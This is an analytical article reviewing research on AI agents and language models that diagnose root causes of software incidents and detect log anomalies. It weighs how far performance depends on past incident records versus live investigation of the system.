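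Tran and colleagues also checked a sample of answers by hand. They judged 99 of 375 root causes correct, or 26.4%, and only seven of those precise. In one incident, a change to the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped customers from attaching files to their support requests. The model gave the cause as "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". Anybody might guess roughly the same from the summary, and it would send an engineer to the wrong place. The models in this sample, which also included two smaller open models, were much weaker than the best available when the benchmark appeared.

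### From similar cases to general lessons

Designers have since replaced much of the 2024 approach. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews the use of AI in running computer systems (AIOps), describes a move from fixed categories to written root cause reports, so the model is no longer limited to the team's own list of labels. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that the earlier designs gave the model a limited and often summarised view, and that relying on static or historical data can make it harder to adapt to the system's current state. Newer agents can look up the connections between services, read code and query the running system, so they depend much less on an engineer having built the right handler.

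Specialised diagnostic agents may be going out of date. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex and Claude Code, the general programming agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, on two public collections of failures. With no preparation for the task, these agents found the complete root cause in 36.1% of cases on average across four models. RCA-Agent, a system designed for this work, did so in 17.9% of cases with the same models.

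The researchers then gave the general agents three successful diagnoses of similar past cases. The average rose only slightly, to 38.4%. The two weakest models improved (DeepSeek-V4 from 20.3% to 30.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26.8% to 34.1%), but the two strongest got worse (GLM-5.2 from 46.2% to 43.4% and GPT-5.5 from 51.2% to 45.3%).

One possible explanation is that a weak model gains from almost any example, while a strong model that would otherwise have investigated properly may follow a precedent that doesn't fit. The researchers didn't check for this, and suggest instead that raw examples contain no general lessons. The test sets were also small. On a set of failures in a telecom system, GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.5% to 27.3%, which appears to mean that it solved three of 11 cases, down from six.

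Their own system, OpsHarness, tries to learn those general lessons. After each diagnosis, the user tells it what the real cause was. It compares successful diagnoses with failed ones and turns the differences into short procedures, tools and rules. Before adopting a change, it tests it on the cases it came from and then on a separate sample of past cases, and it rejects any change that lowers accuracy or adds much to the cost.

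On 15 June, an engineer at a large cloud company was investigating a slow service, saw active database sessions fall from 391 to 52, and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had made no difference. The real cause was a container, an isolated package of software, whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer wrote down how the overloaded container had slowed everything else, and noted that session counts vary with load and aren't reliable evidence by themselves. When another service slowed down six days later, the engineer checked the containers first and found the fault quickly. The note about session counts records a wrong lead, which a typical postmortem leaves out.

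The general agents' average accuracy was 59.0% with lessons of this kind and 41.4% with the rest of OpsHarness but no lessons. The lessons came from earlier cases than the test cases, so the gain can't come from information about later incidents. But both sets of cases came from the same systems, and in one of the two collections, the researchers who built it had deliberately caused all the failures using a short list of fault types. Most of the test cases were therefore probably new instances of familiar failures.

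Some of these lessons could still help with failures that have no precedent, because past incidents can teach a diagnostic system what is normal as well as what has gone wrong before. In one test, an agent without OpsHarness was looking for the cause of a delay at about 02:15. It chose a count of network errors because that number had jumped the most. On that machine, the count was always erratic under load, and the real cause was a much smaller rise in processor use on a container that was normally almost idle. Somebody who had worked with the system for a few months would have known to ignore the error count, whatever the fault was. Huang and colleagues didn't score unfamiliar failures separately, so the size of the benefit for such failures is unknown.

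## What experiments show when failures are new

Some researchers have tested how AI systems handle unfamiliar data in anomaly detection, a simpler task than diagnosis because a program only has to notice from a system's logs that something is wrong, not find the cause. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) kept the settings of six of these programs fixed while dividing the logs into training and test data in different ways. Scores that had been nearly perfect became mediocre or poor.

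### One supercomputer, two ways of testing

One set of logs, BGL, comes from the supercomputer Blue Gene/L. Xiao and colleagues cut it into 47,479 windows of 100 lines each and counted a window as anomalous if it contained at least one alert. About 10% of the windows did. A program called a parser then reduced each line to a template by blanking out details that vary, such as numbers and addresses. For example, "Received block 17 of size 64" and "Received block 52 of size 80" both become "Received block * of size *".

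Three of the detectors count how often each template appears in a window. Logistic regression adds up weighted counts, while random forest and XGBoost combine hundreds of decision trees. A fourth detector uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes the templates in order. The remaining two detectors convert the words of the templates into numbers, so that related messages get similar numbers.

Each detector ranks the windows from most to least suspicious, and its score is the average precision of that ranking. The precision at each true anomaly is the share of windows, from the top of the list down to and including it, that are anomalous. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If there are two anomalies, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of windows that are anomalous,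 which is 0.10 for BGL.

For the random split, Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on 70% of the windows, drawn from the whole period, and tested them on the rest. For the chronological split, they trained on the first 70% and tested on the last 30%.

| Detector | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 0.998 | 0.388 |
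| Counts, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order, LSTM | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Words, XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Under the random split, 88.39% of the test windows contained the same templates, in the same counts, as some training window, so a detector could do well mostly by memorizing. The chronological split removed much of this advantage. Of the 2,746 templates in the logs, 1,222 first appeared in the test period, and 55.5% of the anomalous test windows contained at least one of these new templates.

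The counting detectors put every new template into a single "unknown" category, so they can't tell a new fatal error from a new routine notice. The word-based detectors can use any familiar words in a new message. If the old logs include "cache error" and the new ones "cache parity error", only one word of the new message is unfamiliar. All but 418 of the 1,222 new templates had at least one familiar word, which may be why the word-based XGBoost detector held up best. But the word-based logistic regression did worst of all, so using the words isn't enough by itself.

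A company that chose its detector by its score on the random test would have picked XGBoost with counts (0.998) over XGBoost with words (0.992), but XGBoost with words did much better on later logs.

### How much of the fall is due to novelty

The chronological split changes several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole drop to novelty. The test covers a different period, perhaps with a different mix of failures. The detectors also have less information beforehand. In the random test, Xiao and colleagues prepared the word-based detectors with templates from all the logs, including the test windows, but didn't reveal which windows were anomalous.

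Preparing the word-based XGBoost detector with the later templates as well raised its chronological score from 0.676 to 0.796. This recovered more than a third of what it had lost, without any extra failure examples. The fraction is approximate because scores varied considerably from run to run and the later templates also changed the numbers for old messages. Still, a good part of the loss seems to have come from unfamiliar wording, which engineers could partly fix by updating the vocabulary.

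The share of anomalies doesn't explain the drop, because it was about 10% in both tests. But later logs aren't always hard. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the first half of the logs and tested on the next tenth, XGBoost with counts scored 0.902, although only 1.3% of the windows were anomalous. In the next three periods, each with more training data than the last, it scored 0.376, 0.588 and 0.332. Scores evidently depend a lot on what happens in a particular period. Xiao and colleagues caution that the amount of training data, the anomaly rate and the vocabulary all change together from one period to the next.

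A new template may also not be a new failure, since updates reword old messages and add harmless notices. The BGL scores don't separate new kinds of alerts from familiar alerts in new words. They are good evidence that random splits overstate how well a detector will work next month, but only indirect evidence for the weak form of the claim.

Xiao and colleagues also used logs from HDFS, a system that stores files in blocks across many machines. All the messages about one block form a session. The 575,061 sessions contain only 29 message templates and 589 different patterns of template counts. In a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions repeat a pattern from training, and all six detectors scored at least 0.982.

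The sessions have no reliable order in time, so the researchers used a group-disjoint split, which puts all sessions with the same pattern into the same part of the data. Every pattern in the test was therefore new to the detector. Average scores fell to between 0.624 and 0.867, and the simplest detector, logistic regression with counts, did best.

The test sessions contained no new wording, and their patterns might differ only slightly from those in training. A session with nine copies of a message, for example, has a different pattern from one with eight. The test is harsher than real use in one respect, because the split may withhold from training one of the few patterns that account for most HDFS sessions. A detector in real use would have processed that pattern thousands of times. Withholding such common patterns probably also explains why the scores varied so much. XGBoost with counts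 averaged 0.692, with a standard deviation of 0.175 across five divisions of the data.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Researchers had known for several years about the problem with random splits. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested five neural network detectors on logs from three supercomputers, including BGL. They divided the logs into one-hour windows, trained on 80% of the data and compared a random split with a chronological one. They call the flaw in the random split data leakage, because the training set includes messages logged after some of those in the test set.

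DeepLog, one of the five, learns to predict the next message in normal logs and treats messages it didn't predict as signs of trouble. On BGL, its F1 score fell from 0.927 under the random split to 0.426 under the chronological one. The score fell because DeepLog raised an alarm in 56% of the normal hours, though it still caught 98.8% of the anomalous ones. It could detect that something was new but couldn't tell a new failure from new normal behaviour, and engineers would soon ignore a detector that raised so many false alarms.

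Two other detectors lost much less on BGL. LogRobust fell from 0.981 to 0.967 and CNN from 0.978 to 0.908. Le and Zhang trained both on labelled examples of normal and anomalous hours, and gave them word representations already learned from a large body of general text. On logs from another supercomputer, Thunderbird, LogRobust did slightly better under the chronological split, but that test had only 40 windows.

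Training on the general text may have helped. With BGL windows of 100 lines, LogRobust and CNN each had an F1 score of 0.810 on later logs, while the word-based XGBoost detector in the 2026 study had 0.492. Xiao and colleagues' detector had learned its words only from log templates, so it could not match an unfamiliar word to a familiar one with a similar meaning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different models and amounts of training data, but it fits the idea that a model trained on broader text depends less on the incident record.

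Wijesinghe and Hemmati (2023), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software*, found that a chronological split doesn't always lower detectors' scores. They used two months of logs (170,566 lines) from a company's small online service and trained each detector on about a fifth of the data. LogAnomaly's F1 score was 70.3% with a random split and 77.2% with a chronological one. DeepLog also improved, while LogBERT, a newer design, got much worse. Wijesinghe and Hemmati suggest that a fifth of the data was enough for DeepLog and LogAnomaly to learn what was normal. Chance may also have contributed, since the service had few failures.

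All the detectors did worse on HDFS when the researchers split it by time, although LogBERT lost only two percentage points. The HDFS result is hard to interpret because Xiao and colleagues doubt that the order of the sessions is reliable, and Le and Zhang had ruled out a chronological test because their copy had no timestamps.

The study is more relevant to the strong form of the claim because its detectors trained only on normal logs, so none of the test failures were in their training data. The company's experts sorted the failures into four types, two involving invalid requests and two involving cache trouble. DeepLog and LogAnomaly detected some failures of one type and every failure of the other three. LogBERT missed every failure of those three types. About seven in ten of DeepLog's and LogAnomaly's alarms were genuine, judging by their overall scores.

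A program can detect failures without learning from past ones, because it needs a record only of normal behaviour, which a working service produces all day. Finding the cause is harder, since an engineer who knows only that something is unusual can't tell whether to fix the cache or reject the request.

### Known faults in new places

*Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) tests diagnosis in microservice systems, which consist of many small programs that call one another. For each type of failure, the researchers trained on 60% of the affected components and tested on the other 40%. For example, a diagnostic tool might learn about memory leaks in the payment and search services, then have to diagnose one in the delivery service.

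Two existing tools, DiagFusion and TVDiag, got significantly worse on every dataset. The researchers blame the way these tools represent alerts, which doesn't work for alerts that were absent from training. Their own tool's performance dropped less, but it lost more accuracy at naming the type of failure than at finding the faulty component. This is a little surprising, because only the components were new. The researchers explain that the same failure can look very different in different components. An engineer would call the leak in the delivery service a familiar type of failure, but the alerts it causes may look nothing like those from the leaks in the tool's training data.

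Moving a detector to a different system can be harder still. Xiao and colleagues trained the word-based XGBoost detector on HDFS and tested it on BGL, where it scored 0.191, not far above the 0.10 expected by chance. The detector had no usable words for 91.7% of BGL's templates. When they prepared the detector with BGL's templates included, but without any BGL labels, the average score rose to 0.325, though results varied widely between runs.

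He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of transfer in *OpsLLM*, using language models they had trained to diagnose faults. They injected faults into Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop. The faults included overloaded processors, exhausted memory, slow networks and lost network traffic. Given a summary of the logs, metrics and traces, a model had to pick one component and one fault type from lists of possibilities.

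The largest model from He and colleagues correctly diagnosed 77.4% of a sample of 62 training cases and 79.0% of 300 cases they call "unseen". But the unseen cases came from the same shop and the same fault-injection process, so they are only new instances of the same kinds of fault. The 1.6-point difference equals one case in the smaller sample, so the model had evidently learned to recognise kinds of fault and hadn't just memorised cases.

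The same model got 32.3% right on 365 cases from a different system, taken from a public competition called AIOps2025. Other models scored higher on these cases than on the unseen shop cases, which suggests that the competition cases weren't simply harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 diagnosed 10.3% of the shop cases and 21.6% of the competition cases, and Qwen3-Next, a general model that reasons before answering, diagnosed 11.7% and 27.4%. He and colleagues explain that they graded difficulty by distance from their own training data, so the grades need not apply to other models.

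This comparison is some of the best evidence for the weak form, because the general models' results are a check on how difficult the cases were. On the shop where it had trained, the specialist led Qwen3-Next by 67 percentage points, compared with 5 points elsewhere. A medium-sized version of the specialist did far better than every outside model on the shop, but four general models beat it on the competition cases.

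The training still helped on other systems. The largest model was built from one that got only 6.0% of the competition cases right. He and colleagues also broke Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system, in 50 ways that were new to the medium-sized model. It diagnosed 32% of these faults, 10 percentage points more than the model it was built from. On the shop, it gained 52 points. Some of what a model learns from old faults seems to carry over to other systems, but most of the advantage does not.

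Part of the specialist's lead on the shop may also reflect familiarity with the test's labels. An answer counted as correct only if the component and fault type matched the official labels exactly, including whether the fault lay in one container, a whole service or the underlying machine. The specialist had trained on many labelled examples of this distinction, and the general models hadn't. In an earlier trial, three general models often named the right component but the wrong level, which He and colleagues regard as unreliable reasoning. But an engineer who is told "the payment service" when only one of its containers has failed will still look in roughly the right place. He and colleagues also say that general models tend to mistake symptoms for causes and to rely on only part of the telemetry.

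The competition cases probably included new kinds of fault as well as a new system. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), which combines AIOps2025 with another collection, lists database disturbances and faulty software releases among its faults. Because He and colleagues don't score familiar and unfamiliar kinds separately, we can't tell whether the new faults or the new system hurt performance more. Their models had also trained on more than 14,000 questions and answers from software manuals, Stack Overflow and similar sources, so a database fault missing from the injected failures may still have appeared in the training text.

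### Old tools on a new kind of server

Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, tried to separate the effect of a new system from that of a new fault. They applied 24 methods, most of them designed for ordinary online services, to a server that runs a language model. Such a server depends on GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the model's calculations, and handles many requests together in batches, whereas an ordinary service typically passes each request from one small program to the next.

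The researchers injected three familiar faults (an overloaded processor, a memory leak and a slow network) and one that the methods' designers hadn't planned for. The fourth cut a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts, so the model produced text more slowly. They injected each fault 30 times, spread evenly over three worker programs, and tested whether each method could identify the faulty component among six. Random guessing would be right one time in six, and naming the same worker every time would be right one time in three. Several methods scored exactly one in three on most or all of the faults.

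NSigma looks for measurements that depart unusually far from their recent values. On the familiar faults, it picked the right component first in all of the processor faults, 93% of the network faults and 70% of the memory faults. On the GPU faults, it did so 17% of the time, no better than guessing. CIRCA, another of the stronger methods, picked the right component first in 70% to 80% of the network and memory faults and 20% of the GPU faults.

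The tools failed here because of the measurements they were given, not because they lacked precedents, so the result isn't clean evidence that tools fail on new mechanisms. Methods like NSigma compare the minutes before a fault with the minute during it, so they don't need a library of past incidents. Scheinert and colleagues found that standard GPU measurements, such as utilisation and memory use, hardly changed when the power limit fell. The GPU was just as busy but got less done. The methods had no measurement of its power or of how fast each worker produced text, either of which would probably have revealed the problem.

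As with RCACopilot's handlers, past failures still influenced the result indirectly, because people choose what to measure based on the failures they expect. An engineer could correct this by adding one measurement and wouldn't need any examples of GPU failures.

The new system did cause some diagnostic errors. Trace-based methods, which follow individual requests from one program to another, were designed for a different type of system. They almost never ranked the right component first, even for familiar faults. On this server, most of the work on a request happens inside a single worker, so there is little for a trace to follow. The methods often misidentified the gateway, where requests enter, as the cause because the delays became visible there.

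Scheinert and colleagues conclude that existing tools "do not generalize" to language-model servers. Their results are more encouraging, since NSigma performed well on all three familiar faults in a system it wasn't designed for. But the test was in some ways easier than a real outage, because the methods were given the exact time each fault began and only one fault occurred at a time. The researchers didn't inject software bugs or wrong settings, so the results don't show how the tools would handle these common causes of real incidents.

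### What was new in each test

These experiments often use "unseen" or "new" for quite different things.

| Test | Kind of failure | System | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, BGL | Not separated | Same, later | Many new messages |
| Xiao and colleagues, HDFS | Not separated | Same | New counts of known messages |
| Le and Zhang | Not separated | Same, later | Some new messages |
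| Wijesinghe and Hemmati, company service | None in training | Same, later | Only normal logs in training |
| He and colleagues, shop | Familiar | Same | Similar to training |
| He and colleagues, competition | Probably some new | New | Different from training |
| Scheinert and colleagues, three familiar faults | Familiar | New | Mostly useful |
| Scheinert and colleagues, GPU fault | New to the tools | New | Cause barely visible |

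None of these experiments compares all three degrees of novelty, and none deliberately tests a new combination, such as a retry storm that starts with a full disk. That is a serious gap, because many unfamiliar outages are probably new combinations. The experiments also don't test a mechanism that nobody has described. The GPU fault was new to the tools, but the researchers understood it well enough to cause it with a single command.

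Researchers could run a fairer experiment by training a model on separate cases of full disks and retry storms, then testing it on another full disk, a retry storm caused by a full disk, and a failure whose mechanism was absent from its training. They would also need to train a second copy on examples of all three. If both copies did badly on the retry storm caused by a full disk, that failure would be hard to diagnose even with examples to learn from. If the second copy did much better, the difference would show how much the missing examples mattered. For the new mechanism, the researchers could build a component that follows an invented rule, since a language model may already have read about any real one.

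## Whether investigating the live system removes the limit

The general programming agents that Huang and colleagues tested fully diagnosed more than a third of the failures without any past cases to consult. They queried the data, formed hypotheses and checked them, much as an engineer would. This result is the strongest argument against the claim that the record limits what an AI system can diagnose. If the telemetry and code contain the evidence for a cause, an agent that can search both doesn't need to have read about the failure.

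In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes using the company's model Claude to investigate Claude's own outages. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal errors, and he asked Claude to look into it. Claude traced the errors to a crash in code that processes images. That code had run for weeks without trouble, so Claude read some of the failing requests and found that the crash happened when a request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started that night. The 200 were among roughly 4,000 accounts created at nine a minute with the same email template, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would only have filed a bug report about the crash.

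Claude could not have known from any past incident to look for 22 images. It based each query on the answer to the one before. Claude had a guide by Palcuie to how a request passes through the system and a file describing the company's data tables, but these explain how the system works, not how it has failed. The fraud explains only who triggered the crash. The root cause, as distinguished earlier, was the bug that made 22 images crash the program, and somebody still had to fix it.

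### One investigation, step by step

Many agents work in a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought, takes an action such as running a query, and reads the result before its next thought. The full disk that starts a retry storm is a useful example for this loop because the record contains both faults but not their combination.

In that example, retries raised traffic to a database from 1,000 to 4,000 requests a second and slowed healthy services nearby. Suppose this happens at an online shop, and the agent starts with an alert about the slow services.

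It first searches the incident record and finds three traffic surges from past sales, all of which engineers solved by adding servers. It bases its first hypothesis on these cases and wrongly suspects another surge.

If customers had caused the surge, more requests would be arriving from outside. The agent checks and finds the usual 1,000 a second, so something inside the shop must be multiplying them. The agent can work this out from the general knowledge that requests have to come from somewhere, without a record of any past incident.

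The agent then looks for something that could multiply requests by four. It might get the idea of checking retries from an old postmortem about a retry storm, but it might also get it from a textbook. The code shows that programs retry a failed request three times, which makes four attempts in all.

Retries explain the traffic but not the first failures, since a program retries only after something has failed. The agent sorts the errors by time. The earliest, two minutes before the traffic rose, is a database error about disk space, so the agent checks the disk and finds that it is full.

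Finally, the agent proposes deleting old log files and predicts that traffic will fall back to 1,000 requests a second. If traffic stays at 4,000 after the disk has free space, the overload is sustaining itself (a metastable failure), and the engineers will also have to turn some requests away.

An incident record would have helped an agent very little here, though it would have saved the agent most of the work if the cause had been an ordinary sale. So the strong form of the claim looks wrong in principle for new combinations, as long as an agent can carry out every step, but experiments suggest that agents often can't.

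### Agents that reason badly about ordinary faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* tests six open language models on 300 recorded failures from two demonstration systems. Its 48,000 runs varied how the models worked and what evidence they received. In each run, the model got a list of alerts caused by a single fault and had to give its three best hypotheses, each with a faulty component and a type of fault.

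The best model was Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). At least one of its three hypotheses was fully correct in 36% of cases on the first system and 9% on the second, where random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%. The faults were ordinary ones, of 5 known types on the first system and 15 on the second, so novelty can't explain the low scores.

Working in a loop hardly helped. On the first system, the same model scored 36% when it answered in a single pass and 35% with ReAct. But the single-pass model received all the alerts and a full description of the system at the start, so the agents had no additional evidence to discover. They also couldn't test a repair. We can therefore infer little from this comparison about the benefit of investigating a live system, where most of the evidence is missing at first.

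The researchers also read samples of the models' reasoning and identified 16 kinds of failure. Several of them could have ruined the full-disk investigation. An agent with "anchoring bias" would settle on the traffic surge and ignore other explanations. One that fails to update its beliefs would keep the surge hypothesis after seeing that traffic from outside was normal. One that makes a "temporal misordering" error might blame the traffic for disk errors that came first. Other failures include inventing evidence, blaming the component where a symptom appears, and repeating the same plan without making progress.

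GPT-5 then looked for these failures in 3,073 runs. When it found anchoring, stalled progress, an arbitrary choice of evidence or a failure to update beliefs, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely than when that failure was absent. These failures may not have caused the wrong answers, because a difficult case could produce both. The models often did better with less information, which is stronger evidence that they reasoned poorly. Removing the alerts from request traces raised the share of correct hypotheses by up to about seven percentage points. The models had concentrated on which program called which and overlooked other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine.

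All six models were much weaker than the best available in 2026. The researchers also didn't establish that the alerts contained enough evidence to identify each cause, so some of the wrong answers may have been due to missing evidence.

### Was the evidence there?

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) examined this possibility with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on OpenRCA, a public benchmark of recorded failures. For each failure, the model is given half an hour of telemetry, about two gigabytes, and has to identify some or all of the following: the faulty component, the type of fault, and the time it began, to within a minute. A program picked out unusual measurements in advance, and the model could also search the logs and traces.

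On 70 failures from one deployment of a web shop, the model got everything right in only 17% of cases. Gopal and Krishnan then gave a second agent the correct answers and had it work backwards to find a chain of evidence leading to each one. By this agent's count, the model had got 130 components, fault types or times wrong. The second agent found a chain of evidence leading to the right answer for 120 of these.

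In one case, the fault was a shipping service reading huge amounts of data from disk. The model noted "very large fs reads" (file system reads) but didn't record the amount, which was about 2,410 megabytes. It ruled out the shipping service because trouble there began later, then attributed the fault to the checkout service, where it had recorded 15.5 megabytes.

The model was following a rule in its prompt to favour the component whose trouble began first, the same principle that led to the full disk in the invented example. The rule is sensible when there is one fault, but the benchmark's builders injected faults a median of 26.6 minutes apart, so a half-hour of telemetry often included the end of the previous fault. On a second deployment of the shop, deleting only this rule raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the typical error in the start time fell from 700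 seconds to 34. This was a single run, and Gopal and Krishnan haven't tested their explanation that leftovers from earlier faults misled the model.

The figure of 120 out of 130 also has a serious weakness, which they acknowledge. As in a postmortem, somebody who already knows the answer can find evidence for it that would fit several other answers equally well. The two engineers who checked a sample of the second agent's judgements knew the answers too. The result shows that the data usually contained signs of the true cause, but not that a good engineer who didn't know the answer would have found it.

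### What a low score on a new failure proves

These results weaken one common argument for the claim. A score on new failures alone can't show how much of the difficulty comes from novelty. Suppose an agent diagnoses 20% of new failures. If it diagnoses 90% of familiar ones, novelty is probably a large part of the problem. If it diagnoses only 25% of familiar ones, novelty explains at most a small part, and the agent is bad at diagnosis in general.

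Even a score of zero may prove little. Without past cases, GPT-5.2 solved 14% of the failures on the second deployment. An agent with that success rate would fail ten independent cases in a row about 22% of the time, whether they were new or familiar.

But the same study provides evidence for the weak form. Gopal and Krishnan turned the 70 examined failures from the first deployment into 158 rules and gave them to the model for the second deployment. Under one rule, for example, the model should blame disk reads that jump from almost nothing to a huge volume, even if the processor is also busy. With these rules, the model solved 28 of the 78 cases, up from 11. With rules that GPT-5.2 wrote from only the fault names and the list of measurements, it solved 15.

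So some of what looked like bad reasoning was lack of experience. The model had the measurements, but it needed the record of past failures to identify which ones distinguish one fault from another. This makes it hard to separate reasoning from retrospective competence. An engineer who compares the disk reads of two services may seem to be reasoning well, but may have learned that comparison from an earlier outage.

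The rules also helped least where there were few past examples. For types of fault that had occurred at least four times in the first deployment, the model named the type correctly in 32 of 56 cases in the second, up from 14 without the rules. For types that had occurred once or twice, it was right in one of eight cases with or without the rules. The weak form predicts this pattern, although eight cases is a very small sample. The experiment can't show what would happen with a new type, because every type in the second deployment had also occurred in the first.

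### A familiar failure that looks like something else

Palcuie describes a similar problem at Anthropic. He divides incident response into observing, working out what the observations mean, deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing because it can query every source of data at once and never gets bored. But he doesn't trust it to work out what the observations mean, because it mistakes correlation for cause.

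Claude's servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process a great deal of text again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear. Every time he shows Claude such a graph, it concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. A note in its instructions could fix this mistake, but he expects it to make similar ones elsewhere.

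Claude's mistake is the same as believing in the traffic surge in the full-disk example, and it should be testable in a similar way. The share of their earlier work that the servers find in the cache should stay the same if demand has risen, but collapse if they have lost the cache. Palcuie complains that Claude doesn't stop to look for such a test.

He also says that engineers get this right because they have seen the outage many times. That is also retrospective competence, and it suggests people may not be much better at reasoning about such graphs the first time they see one. His account doesn't measure how often Claude is wrong, and newer models may do better.

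### Learning from investigations

If agents fail mainly because they investigate badly, developers could train them to investigate instead of giving them more postmortems. ResolveAI claims to have done this with SRE-1, a model it announced in November 2026 and trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The model therefore practices deciding what to check next, which it can't do with postmortems.

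The company says this training raised the share of investigations in which the model found the cause from 6.9% to 38.8%, on the same incidents and with the same tools. It describes a test of 49 difficult incidents from live systems, with five runs of each. If the two percentages come from this test, they correspond to 17 and 95 successes in 245 runs. During training, the model could see only data from before the alert, a good precaution because later messages might have revealed the answer.

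These figures come from a press release for a product, in which ResolveAI doesn't say how many of the 49 incidents were of a kind absent from training. The model still learns from past failures, because somebody has to know the cause of a training incident to reward the right answer. It may have learned to investigate well, or it may have learned which causes are common and which queries reveal them. Both would raise the score on the 49 incidents, but only the first would help much with a failure that has a new mechanism.

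ResolveAI's customers also report "up to 95%" accuracy for its complete product. The difference from 38.8% could be due partly to the product's other components and partly to easier alerts. A company choosing such a tool would learn more from the tool's score on incidents unlike those it was trained on than from either number.

### Failures that have no useful precedent

Retrieval is of little use in some industries. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies driverless mining trucks made by Volvo, whose failures it describes as "too varied and rare to solve by retrieving past tickets". The agents can't query a live system either, and work from a short report by whoever noticed the problem, a recording of the truck's run and the source code.

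The reporter's theory about the cause can be a distraction, so one agent removes it before passing the report to the others. A separate agent looks for evidence for and against the theory. Among the others, one builds a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back through everything that could have produced it, and another traces the events in the recording to the code responsible. The system then combines the hypotheses into one list and ranks a hypothesis higher if several agents reached it independently.

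Seegers and colleagues tested this on 12 past incidents. They gave the agents the code as it stood just before the engineers fixed it, so the agents couldn't find the repair. The full system gave three hypotheses per case, and in 10 cases it named a file that the engineers had changed in the fix. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8. The full system cost about $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94.

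In one test, a safety check stopped a truck from unloading on a slope because its trailer was leaning too far. After a remote restart, the truck finished unloading even though it was leaning just as much. The person who reported the incident suspected the choice of unloading spot. Three agents that hadn't seen this theory worked out that the restart had created a new copy of the safety check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and that the truck had finished before then. One of two human experts accepted this explanation, and the other gave it a middling score.

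These results are hard to reconcile with the plainest reading of the strong form, in which a system can find unrecorded causes only by luck, because lucky guesses would rarely pick out the right file in a truck's software. The agents had some help from experience, since their instructions included lists of harmless warnings and rules of thumb that the researchers had tuned on other incidents. The model's training data also surely included descriptions of badly timed safety checks in other software. Most of the 12 failures were probably new combinations, or known kinds of bug in an unfamiliar program, so the results don't show that agents can find new mechanisms.

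Finding the right file is also easier than explaining the failure. One expert accepted an explanation in nine of the 12 cases and the other in four. In three cases, the system pointed to the right file or module but neither expert accepted any of its explanations, so an engineer would have known where to look but might have fixed the wrong thing.

### Signals nobody recorded

If the evidence for a cause is missing, even a perfect reasoner can only guess. A mining truck's recording, for example, contains only what its designers chose to record. An agent on a live system can also measure something new or try a harmless change while the failure is still happening.

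Evidence in the telemetry can also fail to reach the model. *EviRCA* (2026) criticises agents that explore raw telemetry freely as costly and unstable, and has a fixed program extract the evidence before a language model reasons about it. This may well work better for familiar faults, but somebody has to decide in advance what the program will treat as unusual. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's cases, a shop's cart service had to keep resending data over the network. Their program used a single threshold for all the machines, which those running the cart service didn't cross. The model received 253 unusual measurements from that service, but none showed the resending.

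Companies may also have good reasons for restricting access to evidence. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs and says the first complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted what its engineers could look at. An agent bound by the same rules would have had the same difficulty, however well it reasoned.

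### Causes the agent doesn't think of

An agent can test only the hypotheses it comes up with. Its chance of success is *h* × *t*, where *h* is the chance that the true cause is among those hypotheses and *t* is the chance that the agent then picks it. In an invented example where *t* is 80%, and *h* is 95% for a familiar failure but 30% for a new mechanism, the agent succeeds 76% of the time on the familiar failure and 24% on the new one. Perfect testing would raise these rates to 95% and 30%, so better testing might help much less with new failures than with familiar ones.

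A system's design can limit *h* as severely as its record does. GALA, another diagnostic system, uses statistics to list suspects, which language models then investigate. Gopal and Krishnan rebuilt the statistical stage and ran it on the 70 failures from the first deployment. The list included the right component in only 14 cases. It could include only individual copies of a program, so it missed all 51 failures that affected a machine or a whole service. On the second deployment, they ran the complete system. GALA identified the right component in five of the 38 cases in which it was on the list. The models could also look beyond the list, but GALA identified the right component in only two of the 40 cases in which the list omitted it.

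A person's theory can have the same effect. One of the Volvo trucks sometimes failed to recognise the edge of a steep drop. The person who reported the fault had seen the truck briefly exceed its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The single agent, which had read this theory, produced three wrong hypotheses about braking. In the full system, an agent that knew about the excess speed but not the theory found the real cause. The truck looked for dangerous ground only below a certain speed, so going slightly too fast switched the search off.

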